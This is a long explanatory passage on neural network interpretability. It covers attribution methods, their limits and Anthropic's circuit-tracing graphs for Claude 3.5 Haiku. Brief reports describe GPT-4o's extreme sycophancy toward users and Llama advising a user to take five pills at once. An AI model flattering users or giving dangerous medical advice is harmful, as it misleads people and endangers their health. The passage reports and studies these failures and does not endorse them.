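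Later work makes the two methods look less different. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both are approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4, it must be 5. The networks do this only approximately. In one Pizza network with a limit of 59, a unit that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and below it. Other groups of units have different spacings, and together they single out the answer.

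Whether Clock and Pizza networks do the same thing depends on how abstractly we describe them. If networks reliably learn the method these two share, future developers may be able to predict it for modular addition without looking inside. They would be relying on a law that connects training to algorithms, which goes beyond the three kinds of knowledge that Guest and colleagues list. Modular addition is also a toy problem, and nobody has a similarly complete account of a large language model.

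### Understanding the learning rule instead

Another response is to study the process that produces a network instead of describing the finished network in detail. A programmer can define, in fewer than 100 lines of code, a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, what it has learned is spread over millions of weights. If understanding requires a description that a person can take in, the code is a better candidate than the weights. The same may be true of brains, where the rules of development and learning could be far simpler than the connections they produce.

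Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, apply this approach to AI. They point out that nothing about training is hidden. In its basic form, the rule for updating the weights *θ* at step *t* is

*θ*<sub>t+1</sub> = *θ*<sub>t</sub> − *η* ∇*L*(*θ*<sub>t</sub>)

where *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is the direction in which it rises fastest, and *η* is the learning rate, a small number that fixes the size of each step. The difficulty, they argue, is complexity rather than opacity. The rule is short, but developers apply it many times to a huge number of weights that affect one another.

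They expect a theory of this process, or "learning mechanics", to resemble the physics of gases, which describes pressure and temperature without following every molecule. One kind of evidence for it is that simple laws relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Suppose a model's loss were proportional to the computing power used, raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computing power would then reduce the loss by about 11%. A law like this could forecast the average loss over millions of tokens but not whether the model will answer "Austin" or "Houston" to a particular prompt.

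Simon and colleagues intend their theory, learning mechanics, to cover averages and coarse statistics, not specific outputs. They expect it to be the physics of neural networks and interpretability to be the biology. They regard current understanding of training as "primitive", since developers still find their methods largely by trial and error. This is a difficulty for Guest and colleagues, because it suggests that people can write down the learning rule without understanding how learning works.

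### What knowledge of training does explain

Even without a finished theory, knowing how developers built and trained a model explains a lot about how it tends to behave. Training data ends at some date, so a model that can't search the web lacks information about later events. Language models receive text as tokens rather than letters, which helps explain why earlier ones often miscounted the letters in a word.

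People can also use the training objective to reason about a model's abilities. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges describes a model trained on an argument between Alice and Bob. To predict the text well, the model must predict that Alice will keep talking like Alice and Bob like Bob, so it needs some way to represent individual people and their traits. This would help explain why language models can imitate different characters. But such reasoning produces hypotheses that still need testing. Someone who knew only that models receive tokens might expect them to be unable to spell, yet they can spell many words, presumably because the training text contains spellings.

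This level of explanation is sometimes enough to solve a problem. Potts discusses the "extreme sycophancy" of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered and agreed with its users far too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing post-training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit or set of activations responsible for it. OpenAI also looked to training to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins. Guest and colleagues therefore have a point when developers want to understand and correct a broad tendency, because knowledge of training may then be more useful than a map of the network's internal steps.

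Knowing how a system was built and trained is much less useful for explaining a single answer. Gyges describes asking Claude for a poem about bees in a particular metre. The request explains the subject and the metre, and the training data explains why the model can write about bees at all. But each word of the poem also depends on every word of the request, the words before it, a random factor, and the millions or billions of numbers in the network. Gyges can't say how those numbers produced the poem.

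### What a person affected by a decision must receive

The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a practical version of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, she was entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything more. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

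An expert appointed by that court thought the company should at least disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. To make checking possible, the expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule.

The Court of Justice ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A company can't meet this duty through "the mere communication" of a complicated formula or algorithm, or through a detailed account of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The judgment doesn't say that formulas are irrelevant or that companies may always keep them secret. If a company believes that the information includes trade secrets, it must give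 the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

This right applies only to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so it doesn't cover every answer from a chatbot. The ruling also doesn't settle whether engineers understand neural networks. Dun & Bradstreet's staff may have fully understood their scoring formula, but the customer would still have needed an explanation of her own result.

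The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions that it could help to explain how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. For example, the company might tell a customer that she would have passed with a different address. It could often find this out by changing the address and running the assessment again, without knowing the system's internal steps.

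## Attributing an output to parts of the prompt

Changing a customer's address and rerunning a credit assessment tests one part of the input. Input attribution instead scores every part, such as a word, a sentence or a pixel, by how much it contributed to one output. For a language model, the parts are usually tokens or phrases of the prompt, and the output is a number such as the probability the model assigns to "Austin".

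Such a score depends on what the original input is compared with. In the earlier prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing "Dallas" with "Chicago" should make "Austin" very unlikely, but replacing it with "Houston", another city in Texas, should change little. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) therefore define an attribution relative to a baseline, an input representing the absence of information. They suggest a black image for pictures and an embedding of zeros for text.

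### Three ways to compute a score

The simplest method is deletion. A researcher runs the model with and without a part and subtracts:

deletion score of part *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the output number for the full prompt *x*. The method needs no access to the model's internals. A user of a closed chatbot can remove a sentence, ask the question many times and count how often the answer changes. Testing an open model in its place is risky. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared 11 models on 400 prompts under new system prompts. The models' predictions agreed moderately (an average r² of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the shifts that the new system prompts caused hardly agreed (0.09).

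A second method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly. For text, these are the numbers in each token's embedding. The gradient can mislead because it covers only tiny changes. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output has risen by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero.

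Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input and multiplies by the distance:

IG<sub>i</sub> = (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which matches the rise. The scores of all the inputs always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

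Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To compute them for a prompt, a researcher starts from the baseline, adds the parts one at a time in some order, and records how much the output changes as each part arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With *n* parts, and *v*(*S*) for the output when only the parts in the set *S* are present, the formula is

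φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* plus *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the method popular under the name SHAP. A prompt with 20 sentences has about a million possible subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Integrated gradients need only 20 to 300 runs, according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

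Both methods are complete, but they can divide the total differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients follow the straight line between the start and end points, where the first number is always the smaller, so they give it all the credit. Shapley values change one number at a time and average over both orders. In either order the output rises only at the second change, so each number gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, admit that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

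### Two phrases in a prompt

Suppose that when a user asks for a dinner recipe, an assistant gives a meat-free one with probability 0.1. If the user adds "My sister is vegetarian" and "I'm cooking for my sister", the two remarks together raise the probability to 0.9, but neither has any effect alone. If the user instead adds "I'm vegetarian" and "I don't eat meat", either remark alone is enough to raise it to 0.9.

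| | Neither phrase | One phrase | Both phrases | Deletion score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Either suffices | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases because, in any order, one phrase adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing. If both phrases are needed, the one added second adds the 0.8, and if either suffices, the one added first does. Each phrase comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.4.

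The deletion score measures how much the probability would change if one phrase were missing and the rest stayed. A user who wants to know whether removing one remark will bring back the meat recipes needs this number. But deletion scores don't divide up the total rise of 0.8. They add up to 1.6 when both phrases are needed and to zero when either suffices, although the phrases clearly had an effect. A phrase's Shapley value is its average share of the rise. The two Shapley values always add up to 0.8, but a value of 0.4 doesn't show whether deleting the phrase would change anything. With only two phrases, it is better to report all four probabilities.

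A word's measured importance also depends on which number researchers use to represent the output. In the earlier "Dallas, Texas" example, deleting "Dallas" halves the lead of "Austin" over "Houston" but barely changes the probability of "Austin". Two researchers could both calculate the effect correctly and still disagree about how important "Dallas" was, because one measured the lead and the other measured the probability.

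### Maps that barely depended on the model

Much of the early work on attribution concerned image classifiers. Researchers displayed the scores as saliency maps, with the highest-scoring pixels brightest, and often judged a method by whether its maps looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what the classifier had learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

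Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, as did a combination of it with GradCAM. Their maps did not change even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

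When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original map. The researchers found that the image dominates such maps because the method multiplies the gradients by the pixel values.

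Later researchers modified some methods to pass these tests, as in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019). Whether a method passes also depends on the images and the threshold for passing. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), both methods that had failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests passed the weight test on images of pneumonia and collapsed lungs. Researchers still use the test, for example on a new image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing is weak evidence, however, because a method that turned the weights into random-looking noise would also pass.

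### What a complete score cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general limit. Its theorem covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that are complete and linear, which means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. People often use such scores to predict how an output would respond to a small change, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant. The theorem shows that no rule based only on the score can be guaranteed to do this better than guessing, unless the user knows more about the model.

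For example, suppose a model rates loan applicants by income alone, and gives 0.3 at a baseline of €20,000 and 0.5 at the applicant's €50,000. Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.2, whether the rating is rising, flat or falling near €50,000. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some sufficiently flexible model has both. The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, so it doesn't directly cover a phrase that is either present or absent. But the recipe example has a similar problem, since a Shapley value of 0.4 is compatible with a deletion score of 0.8 or 0.

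This is a worst-case result, and attribution might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attribution scores could identify which way to change an input to raise the output, and which inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

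One recommended approach is to state exactly what the user wants to know and then run the model on many changed inputs. This can take a lot of computation. In one example, reliably detecting whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs, assuming the model's output can't change too abruptly.

The theorem limits what users can infer from attribution results. Some later papers misdescribe it as showing that desirable properties of attribution methods conflict, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity. These papers include *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) and *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), which also make useful points. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for an input to be absent, and that researchers should report these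 assumptions along with the scores. Caraker and colleagues prove that when two inputs carry much the same information, retraining a model can reverse their order of importance. That result concerns rankings over a whole dataset, so it doesn't show that a score for one output of one fixed model is wrong.

### Prompts unlike anything in training

The theorem doesn't apply to deletion because deletion measures the change directly, but the shortened prompt may not be a fair test. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that a classifier's score might drop after a researcher altered some pixels "simply because the network has never seen anything like it in training". The same can happen with text. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) checks its scores on models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 by setting the most important tokens to zero and measuring how far the probability falls, although models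 never encounter zeroed tokens in ordinary training.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that unnatural text can trigger unrelated behaviour such as refusals, and that a language model can use stored knowledge when part of the prompt is missing. In tests on biographies, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing even the most important sentences had a limited effect, because the models could write plausible text from memory. A low deletion score in such a case correctly shows that the model could do without the sentence, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the sentence when it was there.

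One way to avoid broken prompts is to replace a token instead of deleting it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could have stood in the same place, weighted by how probable the model finds it there. The score is

*A* = log [P(response given the prompt) / P(response given the prompt with that token unknown)]

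Suppose that in the prompt about the state capital, the city can only be "Dallas" (10%), "Chicago" (50%) or "Miami" (40%), and that the probability of "Austin" is 0.9 after "Dallas" and 0.01 after the others. With the city unknown, the probability of "Austin" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099. The probability with "Dallas" is about 9 times as high, and the natural logarithm of that ratio gives "Dallas" a score of 2.2. Every prompt in this calculation is an ordinary sentence. But in "I live in Dallas, Texas", the likely replacements are other cities in Texas, so "Dallas" would still get a score near zero.

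### Training a model on missing words

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose changing the training instead. They argue that an attribution is faithful only if it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention and if training has prepared the model for that intervention. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens. During training, a mask token replaces a random share of the text, from almost none to almost all, so the model learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". In the final stage of training, the developers kept masking users' instructions as well as the answers, so a researcher can mask "Dallas" without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

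This answers the objection about unfamiliar prompts well, but it supports some scores better than others. Madsen and colleagues define a token's score by a form of deletion, as the change when the mask replaces the token. The scores they display, however, come from integrated gradients, with the mask's embedding as the baseline. They describe the whole path from the mask to the token as familiar to the model, but training includes only the two ends. A point halfway between the mask and "Dallas" isn't the embedding of any token. None of their four interpretability measures tests whether these scores predict the effect of masking, so masking a token directly is the safer test. Even then, if either of two phrases is enough to produce the output, masking only one of them would show no effect.

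Steerling-8B also divides each token's score exactly into contributions from concepts with human-readable labels, concepts without labels, and a remainder. After the final stage of training, labelled and unlabelled concepts together accounted for about 89% of the total. The design may make the model less capable. The version trained to follow instructions averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks. Of the five open models of similar size in the comparison, one scored lower, at 27.9%, and the best three, all trained with more computing power, scored between 51% and 56%. Most language models are not trained on masked text, although developers can fine-tune an existing model on it.

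### From dependence to explanation

A deletion score from a valid test is good evidence that an output depends on part of the prompt, and often that is all people need to know. For example, if a company wants to know whether an assistant's opinion of a job application depends on the applicant's name, it can change the name on many applications and compare the results.

The score doesn't identify the steps between the prompt and the output. "Dallas" could get the same high score whether the network first identifies the state or has memorised the answer. To find out which, researchers have to examine the network's activations. Attribution graphs, for example, map how internal features influenced one another on a single prompt. Researchers can also ask the model what it relied on, but its reply is another output that needs checking.

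The score also doesn't explain why the model depends on that part of the prompt. An assistant might rate applications differently by name because of patterns in its pretraining text, or because of the answers its developers preferred in post-training. Changing the name would have the same effect in both cases, so a developer who wants to remove the cause has to look at the training data.

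## Tracing the internal steps behind one output

To find out whether a network identifies Texas as a step between "Dallas" and "Austin", researchers first need to find something inside it that represents Texas. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for finding such representations and mapping how they lead from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

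### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can look at single neurons in the network's MLPs, but in language models these are often polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron is active for Texas, cooking verbs and closing brackets, a researcher learns very little from seeing it active after "Dallas". Some neurons do have a fairly clear meaning, such as the ones in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words.

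Superposition is one likely reason that single neurons are hard to interpret. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts with the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). This works as long as only one concept is present at a time. But each neuron is active for two of the three concepts, so seeing that one neuron is active isn't enough to tell which concept is present.

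Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that stand for one recognisable thing. One tool for this is a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate an MLP. It receives the same input as the MLP and has to produce nearly the same output, but it has far more units, and nearly all of them must be zero at any given token. If *x* is the MLP's input and *y* its output, the transcoder computes

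*a* = *f*(*W*<sub>in</sub> *x*) and *ŷ* = *W*<sub>out</sub> *a*

where *a* is the list of feature activations, *ŷ* is the imitation of *y*, and *f* sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared error between *y* and *ŷ*, plus a penalty for active features. A heavier penalty leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation worse. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, a 2024 paper, tried this on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to study how GPT-2 small compares numbers.

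Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the running total at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token on average, and it imitates the MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%. The training penalty keeps the number of active features small. People can often interpret the resulting features, although the training doesn't require them to be interpretable. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

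### From a substitute network to a graph

A researcher could replace every MLP in a model with its imitation and study this more readable network instead. But the errors add up from layer to layer. In a test on an 18-layer research model, the substitute and the original agreed on the most likely next token for only 50% of prompts. (This was a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.)

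They therefore correct the substitute separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record the proportions that attention uses to move information between positions, along with the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's imitation of it. They then hold attention at the recorded proportions and add the differences back as error terms. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder failed to capture. The match is therefore not evidence that the explanation is right.

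Holding attention fixed makes the arithmetic simple. (The researchers do the same with normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers in each layer.) The direct influence of one feature, *s*, on a later one, *t*, is then a product:

influence of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

Apart from constants, a feature's total input is the sum of the influences on it. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature (activation 5, weight 0.6), 1 from a "state" feature (activation 2, weight 0.5) and 0.5 from error terms. The total is 4.5, and the "Dallas" feature supplies two-thirds of it.

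An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program calculates each node's total influence on the output along all paths and removes the nodes and arrows that mattered least. This usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers can choose to keep more or fewer nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for. For one prompt about an acronym, it was 0.70 at the default setting, which kept 55 nodes, and 0.87 at a setting that kept 236.

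Researchers then label and group the features by hand. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages in which it is highly active and checks which output tokens it promotes. Features that play similar roles are grouped together. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but if only the word's first letter matters for a prompt, the researcher can treat them as one. The finished diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing feature activations in that model.

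### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, "capital" features activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin" features, and all three groups raise the score of the token "Austin".

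Lindsey and colleagues tested this by inhibiting one group at a time in Haiku itself. They set the group's features to a negative multiple of their normal values, which pushes the computation the other way instead of just removing the group's effect. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" led Haiku to give answers that weren't capitals.

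The researchers also made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Its structure matched the first graph's, but it ran through "California" to "Sacramento". They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although "Dallas" was still in the prompt. Similar swaps worked with other places, but the features for places that weren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

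If Haiku had only memorised that "Austin" goes with "Dallas" and "capital", changing the state features would not have produced "Sacramento". So the network represents the state in an intermediate step, and later parts use it to choose a capital. But the graph also contains direct arrows from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so Haiku may have memorised the answer as well. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning exists alongside this shortcut. The swap doesn't show how much each contributed to the original answer, because a large change to the state features could override the shortcut.

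### Planning a rhyme

Some of Haiku's internal steps concern words that it hasn't written yet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. So Haiku didn't wait until the end of that line to look for a word that rhymed and made sense.

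When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". Changing the planned word at any other position had no effect. The "rabbit" features also promoted comparisons, which helps explain the word "like" in the middle of the line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

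They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed them in the others, or Haiku may not always plan.

### How well graphs predict interventions

To test how reliable the arrows are beyond a few successful cases, Ameisen and colleagues compared many predictions with real interventions. They used the graphs to calculate how strongly one feature influenced another, then ablated the first feature in the original model and measured how much the second changed. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured change was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly.

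They also made the same changes in the corrected substitute and in the original, and compared the effects on later activations. One layer later, the effects were in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore reasonably accurate over a few layers, but unreliable for precise effects at the end of a long chain.

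Some of the agreement in the case studies comes from how the researchers intervene. They hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. They typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. They also change whole groups of features at once and keep attention fixed. But they choose their labels and groups before measuring the results, and they give most weight to changes in the model's final output, which the intervention method doesn't guarantee. The swap to "Sacramento" is convincing mainly because few wrong accounts of the network would have predicted that word.

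### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes and say that even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many graphs are uninformative because they take attention patterns as given. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Presumably, it did so because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". When Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph leads back to option B without showing how the network identified 1945 as correct. A July 2025 extension, listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits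 Thread* feed of Anthropic's interpretability papers, explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the graphs.

Error terms have no incoming arrows, so a researcher who traces a path back to one can go no further. In one test, Haiku refused a malware request partly written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

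Even small errors compound over several steps. If error terms supplied 20% of the input to every node, only 51% of the influence on the output (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would still be traceable after three steps back. The replacement score measures how much of the influence runs back to the prompt through features alone. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an average score of 0.617 over 100 prompts with a new way of training transcoders, the best of the four designs it compares. But a good score doesn't mean the substitute could replace the whole model without error terms. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats that as a separate test, and describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

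An answer can also depend on inactive features, which the graphs leave out by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless something suppresses them, as features for familiar names do. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher would have to think of looking for the "can't answer" features and then find out what suppressed them.

The labels are often too simple. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active for all of them, so a label like "say 'during'" hides finer distinctions. In arithmetic, where they could check features against every possible sum, they found they had misread several features when relying only on text examples.

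The graph may show the wrong number of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a toy model with a known mechanism and finds that a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a chain of steps as a sum of single steps without changing the output. The penalty on active features can encourage this rewriting. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer.

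In the Dallas graph, a bias towards fewer steps is unlikely to have created the Texas step, but it could have made part of the route through Texas look like a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

### Blind tests on an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, four in the version they mainly studied. In the layers they traced, separate weights process the prompt and the image, and information passes between the two through attention. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, not a whole picture. They tested several explanations on whole sets of prompts, using annotators who did not know which images came from an altered run.

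When the prompt asks for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 often draws a red one. In the graph for a "red" feature, features active on the words "stop sign" increased that feature's input, and features for the requested colour reduced it. This suggests suppressing the associations with red objects as well as the "red" feature itself. Mazur and colleagues tried this on eight prompts about objects in unusual colours, with 30 images for each.

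| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and three features often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three features chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Choosing features from the graph clearly worked better than suppressing the "red" feature alone. But choosing features that tend to be active alongside "red", which doesn't require a graph, gave almost the same colour results, and the difference of 5.4 points was not statistically significant. The graph's main advantage was that it led to fewer ruined objects, but the features chosen from it still destroyed the object in all 30 images of a blue strawberry. Only one annotator judged the images, although a vision-language model that relabelled them found a smaller difference in the same direction.

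The researchers also made these interventions extreme by multiplying the features' activations by −80. They ran them in the original network, but used transcoders in place of the MLPs containing the altered features. The results show that the features can change the colour, but are weaker evidence of how much each feature contributed at its normal strength.

Another test examined when the text affects the image. In the graphs, the text supplied on average 90% of the influence at the first step and only 5% at the last. If the graphs are right, suppressing the text features for "cat" should remove the cat only when done early. Suppressing them during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none of 36. Earlier research had already found that these models rely on the text mostly at the start, so the test served more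 to check the graphs than to find something new.

Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. This selection is less biased than keeping only the successes. The graphs were still far from complete. For features in the image part, other features accounted for 46% of the input and error terms for 30%.

### Describing graphs automatically

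Labelling one graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process and uses ordinary MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. A neuron can have many meanings, but it might play only one role on a particular set of prompts. For each neuron, the program records how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely output token. It then groups neurons with similar records.

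A language model writes a description of each group, and another model predicts the group's records from the description alone. The closer the prediction, the higher the description scores. On eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of what activated a group scored about as well as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78). The automatic descriptions of a group's effects on the output scored better than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65).

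Arora and colleagues then ran the program on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing a group for the first token of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing most other groups individually had little effect. The experiment used a different model, a different unit of analysis and an automatic procedure, but its results fit the division in Haiku's graph between finding the state and naming its capital.

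They also examined a harmful answer. When an impatient user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills, Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. It gave harmful advice in 28% of responses. This rose to 88% when the researchers set a group that responds to "pills" to zero, and to 90% when they doubled a group that responds to "ridiculous". So the word "pills" seems to trigger some caution, while "ridiculous" seems to make the harmful answer more likely. Setting the "pills" group to zero also made 21% of responses incoherent.

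Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler procedure. A language model groups the features using short descriptions of them, which costs between 3 and 61 cents per graph. They labelled 1,000 graphs for text from Wikipedia, had another language model choose ten for them to review, and found two of the ten interesting. In one, the text was about a highway that follows "the North". Features for rivers were active before the model wrote "Fork", and it went on to name a river. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, so the share of interesting graphs among the 1,000 is unknown and can't be compared with Anthropic's one in four. On arithmetic prompts, the automatic labels were too coarse to show structure that researchers already knew about.

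Much of the recent work uses small models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe software for tracing Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model that also takes images, though human experts still produce the final circuits.

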